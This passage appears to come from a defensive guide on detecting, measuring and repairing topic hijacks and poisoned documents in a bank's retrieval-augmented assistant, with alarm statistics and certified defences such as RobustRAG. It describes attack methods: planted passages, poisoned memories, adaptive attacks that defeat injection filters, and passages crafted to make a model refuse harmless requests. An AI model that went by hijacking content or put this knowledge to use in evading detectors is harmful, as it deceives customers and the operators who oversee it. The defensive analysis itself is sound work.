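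N = r_p0 − r_p1 and H = r_c1 − r_c0,

where N is the improvement under attack and H is any harm that the defence does when there is no attack.

One defence, TrustRAG, removes groups of suspiciously similar passages and has the model resolve conflicts among the rest. On 100 questions with one planted passage each, the attacker's answer appeared 60 times without TrustRAG and 60 times with it. TrustRAG prevented 20 of the original cases but introduced 20 new ones, so N was 0. If only the prevented cases were counted, TrustRAG would appear to have stopped a third of the attacks that succeeded without it.

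Dahal and Xiong then read those 40 pairs of answers. Sixteen of the 20 preventions were real, but only six of the 20 new cases were. In the other 14, the assistant had named the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. Tests for topic hijacks can go wrong in the same way. For example, an assistant that warns a customer about a hidden instruction to discuss lighthouses mentions lighthouses without having been hijacked. The test should therefore judge whether the answer addresses the request, and someone should read a sample of the verdicts.

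Even a mild defence needs this test. When Dahal and Xiong told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the number of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35 to 61 out of 100.

The bank's staff could run a few hundred everyday questions in all four conditions, with attacks from every entry point: a web page, a retrieved document, a saved memory, the system prompt, pasted text and an image. An operator who hosts the model can also test a copy with a trigger trained into it. The tests should vary the amount of planted material too, because one of Dahal and Xiong's detectors, which checked for unusual retrieval scores, caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage but none with five.

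### Unfamiliar attacks and misplaced thresholds

Staff should tune the detector on some types of attack and keep other types for the final test. Otherwise the detector may learn a quirk of the examples. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences and found that in at least eight, the planted documents contained the target question word for word. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from one set of planted passages, the software still retrieved 93% of them, but the share missed by RAGuard, a published filter, rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

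Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used. A ROC AUC is no substitute, because it measures only how well a detector ranks attacks above normal cases. Kumar and Sahaym built a filter that at first caught every planted medical document. After they padded the documents to a normal length with shuffled words, the filter still ranked them usefully, with a ROC AUC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at the existing threshold. When the threshold was reset to allow 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%.

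Setting a target false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that a check will meet it, either. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, another method set to flag 1% of clean documents flagged 10.3%.

To set a threshold, the bank could score 10,000 recent answers from a period without known trouble and choose the cutoff that flags 1% of them. It should then confirm the rate on a later week's answers, and repeat both steps whenever the model, the system prompt or the embedding model changes. Zhang and colleagues similarly advise users of JailGuard to tune its settings on their own system. With 10,000 answers, the measured false-positive rate should be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true rate. Estimates of the catch rate are less precise because test attacks are scarcer. A detector that catches 90 of 100 test attacks could have a true catch rate from about 83% to 94%.

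### Attackers who know the detector

Testing a detector on a fixed set of attacks shows how well it handles people who aren't trying to evade it. Nasr and colleagues, whose adapted attacks defeated MELON and DataSentinel, also defeated much simpler defences, such as the sandwich defence and special marking symbols. A standard set of attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as one time in a hundred, while attacks adapted to each defence nearly always succeeded. Of four classifiers that look for injected text, three let through more than nine in ten adapted attacks and the fourth about seven in ten, and combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

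The attacks came from computer searches, a model trained to write better attacks, and a public competition with over 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded about two thirds of the time, but people working collectively broke every case. The attacks aimed to produce forbidden content, trigger unauthorised actions or change the task, so the figures don't give a success rate for topic hijacks. They do show that a low attack success rate on a public test set is weak evidence of safety. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) similarly found that the first layer of its defence failed against the mildest adaptive attacker its researchers could construct.

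For a realistic test, the bank can give a colleague or contractor a full description of the detector, its score for every attempt and several days to beat it. People should check the apparent successes, because Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool automatic graders too. If the tester fails, a more skilled attacker might still succeed, so a measured catch rate applies only to attackers like those in the test. Filters are still worth having because they are cheap and stop careless attackers.

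### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the bank's assistant handles a million chats, of which 100 are hijacked. The detector catches 90% of hijacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal chats. It raises 90 true alarms, but 1% of the other 999,900 chats is 9,999 false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of chats that are hijacked, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate. Here it is 0.9%, so staff would read about 112 flagged chats for each hijack they found.

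Raising the catch rate hardly helps, because catching every hijacked chat would add only ten true alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one normal chat in 11,000. None of the relevance checks or output comparisons described earlier has shown a rate that low on ordinary conversations.

### Counting alarms together

The same detector works much better against a hijack that affects many customers at once, if the operator watches how many alarms it raises. Among 1,000 normal answers, the expected number of flags is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If errors are independent, the standard deviation is

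√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1,

so most batches have between 4 and 16 flags. Now suppose that a hijack affects 5% of answers. The detector flags about 45 of the 50 hijacked answers and 9 or 10 of the 950 normal ones, for a total of about 55. That is some 14 standard deviations above normal, although nobody could be sure about any single flagged answer.

An alarm set at 25 flags would almost certainly go off during this hijack. In normal times, it would go off about once in 24,000 batches, or 24 million answers. An alarm set at 20 would catch slightly smaller hijacks but give about three false alarms per million answers.

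Real errors tend to cluster, for example when a new product brings in many oddly phrased questions. The normal spread between batches will therefore probably be wider than the formula gives, so the operator should estimate it from past batches.

The overall rate can't reveal the 100 hijacked chats in a million, because they add less than a tenth of a flag to each batch, but counting flags by customer might. Suppose 100,000 customers have ten chats each, and the hijacked chats all belong to ten customers with poisoned memories. An alarm for any customer with four or more flags would find all ten almost every time. It would wrongly pick out a normal customer only about once in five million chats, again if errors are independent. But in practice, someone who always writes in fragments may collect flags for innocent reasons. Counts by retrieved document, prompt version and model version work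 in the same way and also suggest where to look for the cause.

### Which checks to run first

The RAG defences that Kumar and Sahaym timed on a desktop processor took from less than a thousandth of a second per question, for one that looks for duplicate documents, to over seven seconds, for one that looks for contradictions. It makes sense to run a fast check on everything and use the slow ones only on answers that fail it.

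1. **Score the relevance of every answer.** The bank could train a small, fast classifier on requests and answers, much as Chua and colleagues trained theirs on system prompts and requests. Such a classifier gives a probability, which allows two cutoffs: one for logging an answer and a stricter one for withholding it.
2. **Rerun only the flagged answers.** A swap test with five requests would need five million extra model calls for a million chats, but only about 50,000 for the 10,089 flagged ones. JailGuard, with eight extra queries each, would need about 81,000.
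3. **Have people read what is left.** If the swap test catches 90% of the remaining hijacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal answers, staff receive 81 real cases and about 500 false ones. One in seven is now real, compared with one in 112 before.

The last calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors, which is partly reasonable for this pair. A clarifying question may score badly for relevance, but it should pass the swap test because the assistant answers the other requests normally.

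Staff should also run a fixed set of test questions on the live system after every change to the prompt, model, documents or software. The questions should take the same route as a customer's, so that they test retrieval and memory too. If a hijack affects 5% of requests at random, the probability that 50 questions reveal it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The set should also run on a schedule, in case somebody makes a change without recording it. A few questions should vary, as in the swap test. This test will miss a hijack that needs a trigger or affects only one customer's memory.

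### Restoring service

When the checks point to a hijack, staff can restore service before they know exactly how it happened, as long as they first save the full context and the current versions of everything they will change.

1. **Withhold the off-task answer.** The customer should get a short, honest notice and a way to reach a help page or a person.
2. **Regenerate the answer without the suspect material.** The new attempt should start from the customer's own messages, without the earlier hijacked replies. It should pass the relevance check before the customer sees it.
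3. **Clear the suspect memory or document.** If the bad memory isn't yet known, turning the memory feature off for that customer is a quick substitute.
4. **Roll back the prompt or model if many customers are affected.** Staff should restore a combination that worked before, since an old prompt may behave differently with a new model. An older model may also be easier to hijack, so this is a temporary measure.
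5. **Test the repair.** Staff should repeat the failing questions and the fixed set, then watch whether flags return to about ten per thousand.

Two recent methods automate parts of the second step. *ShieldRAG* (2026) uses the first candidate answers to guide a second search that excludes the documents those answers came from. The final answer draws on the new documents and the model's own knowledge. The paper acknowledges that the new documents could also be poisoned. *MINE* (2026) keeps only the pieces of retrieved text most relevant to the user's request, which should remove a paragraph on lighthouses from an answer about overdrafts. Attacks designed with full knowledge of MINE still succeeded 23.20% of the time.

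Regeneration doesn't remove the cause. *DenialRAG* (2026) points out that all five defences it tested act after the poisoned document is in the store. Until staff delete the document and stop the software from importing it again, any relevant question can trigger the attack again. An altered prompt will also return if the person who changed it still has access, so xAI promised stricter review as well as a reversal.

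### Answering from each document separately

Finding a planted document takes time, and some RAG designs can keep working while it is still there. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced one called RobustRAG. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Give the model the question with only one of the retrieved passages, and repeat this for each passage.
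2. Discard replies that say the passage has no relevant information.
3. Collect the keywords in each remaining answer, and count how many answers contain each one.
4. Drop keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. Ask the model to answer the question from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

If one of ten passages makes the model write about lighthouses, "lighthouse" appears in only one answer, so the method discards it, however often that answer repeats it. A second version combines the separate runs at each token by adding the probabilities they give to each possible next token.

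The design allows a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the attack is. Suppose the leading answer to a multiple-choice question is more than k′ votes ahead among the honest passages. An attacker with k′ planted passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the result can't change. For free text, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of keywords the attacker could cause to survive and take the worst resulting answer.

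With Mistral-7B and ten passages, the keyword version of RobustRAG answered 71% of one set of short questions correctly. For 38% of the questions, its answer was guaranteed to stay correct whatever an attacker put in one passage. That share falls to zero when the attacker controls five of the ten passages. In tests, planted instructions succeeded 66% of the time against ordinary RAG and 15% of the time against RobustRAG.

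RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It lost little accuracy on short answers but more on long ones, because a list of keywords loses detail. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) proposed a remedy that also answers from each passage separately, but then uses a small model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. The software keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't conflict, preferring highly ranked passages in a tie, and gives those passages to the main model in full. The results below are for GPT-4o mini with ten passages, one of which contained a planted instruction in the attacked runs. Short answers show percentage accuracy, and biographies show a model judge's score out of 100.

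| Task and condition | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, no attack | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| Short answers, top passage attacked | 31.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Short answers, last passage attacked | 41.0 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, no attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, top passage attacked | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies, last passage attacked | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

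ReliabilityRAG avoids most of the loss, but its contradiction test may work poorly against topic hijacks. Shen and colleagues assume that an attacker wants a specific output that conflicts with the honest answers. A description of a lighthouse lens doesn't contradict an overdraft fee, so the software might keep both. Checking each separate answer for relevance before the contradiction test would fix this.

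Later methods are also designed to save computation. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the embeddings of different combinations of passages and chooses a combination close to the majority, which avoids writing an answer for every passage. With a fifth of the passages poisoned, it reached 71% accuracy on one dataset and cut attack success to 1%. It is meant for false facts, not planted instructions. *RAGSentinel* (2026) matched ordinary RAG's accuracy of 82% in one test without an attack. In another test, with planted false facts, attacks on RAGSentinel succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 6% for RobustRAG and 38% for ordinary RAG.

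All these methods work only when a minority of the passages are bad. If the order to discuss lighthouses is in the system prompt or a saved memory, every separate run includes it, so the vote for lighthouses is unanimous. The methods also do poorly on questions that require combining facts from several passages.

### Detectors that block too much

In the million-chat example, a detector that withholds every answer it flags would deny service to 9,999 customers to protect 90, causing more disruption than the attacker.

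Defences that delete documents can do this on a larger scale. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on questions about invented events, which a model can't answer from memory. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. Honest documents on one subject resemble one another, so a filter that flags suspicious similarity can mistake them for a coordinated attack. *GuardRAG* (2026), which also removes suspicious groups of documents, acknowledges this risk.

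An attacker can also trigger a safeguard to block harmless requests, as Zhang and colleagues did to Llama Guard 3 with short strings. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, did this by planting passages in a document store. The passages steered the model towards a dangerous question, so its safety training made it refuse the user's harmless one. One passage could block several related questions. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time in many settings, though the models tested are now old.

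Automatic blocking should require stronger evidence than logging does, such as a very low relevance score or agreement between two different checks. When a check rejects a document, the assistant can often still answer from the remaining documents. One person could set off an alarm based on the number of flags by sending hundreds of nonsense messages. Limiting how many flags each account can add to the count makes this harder. A person should also confirm the problem before anyone takes the whole assistant offline.
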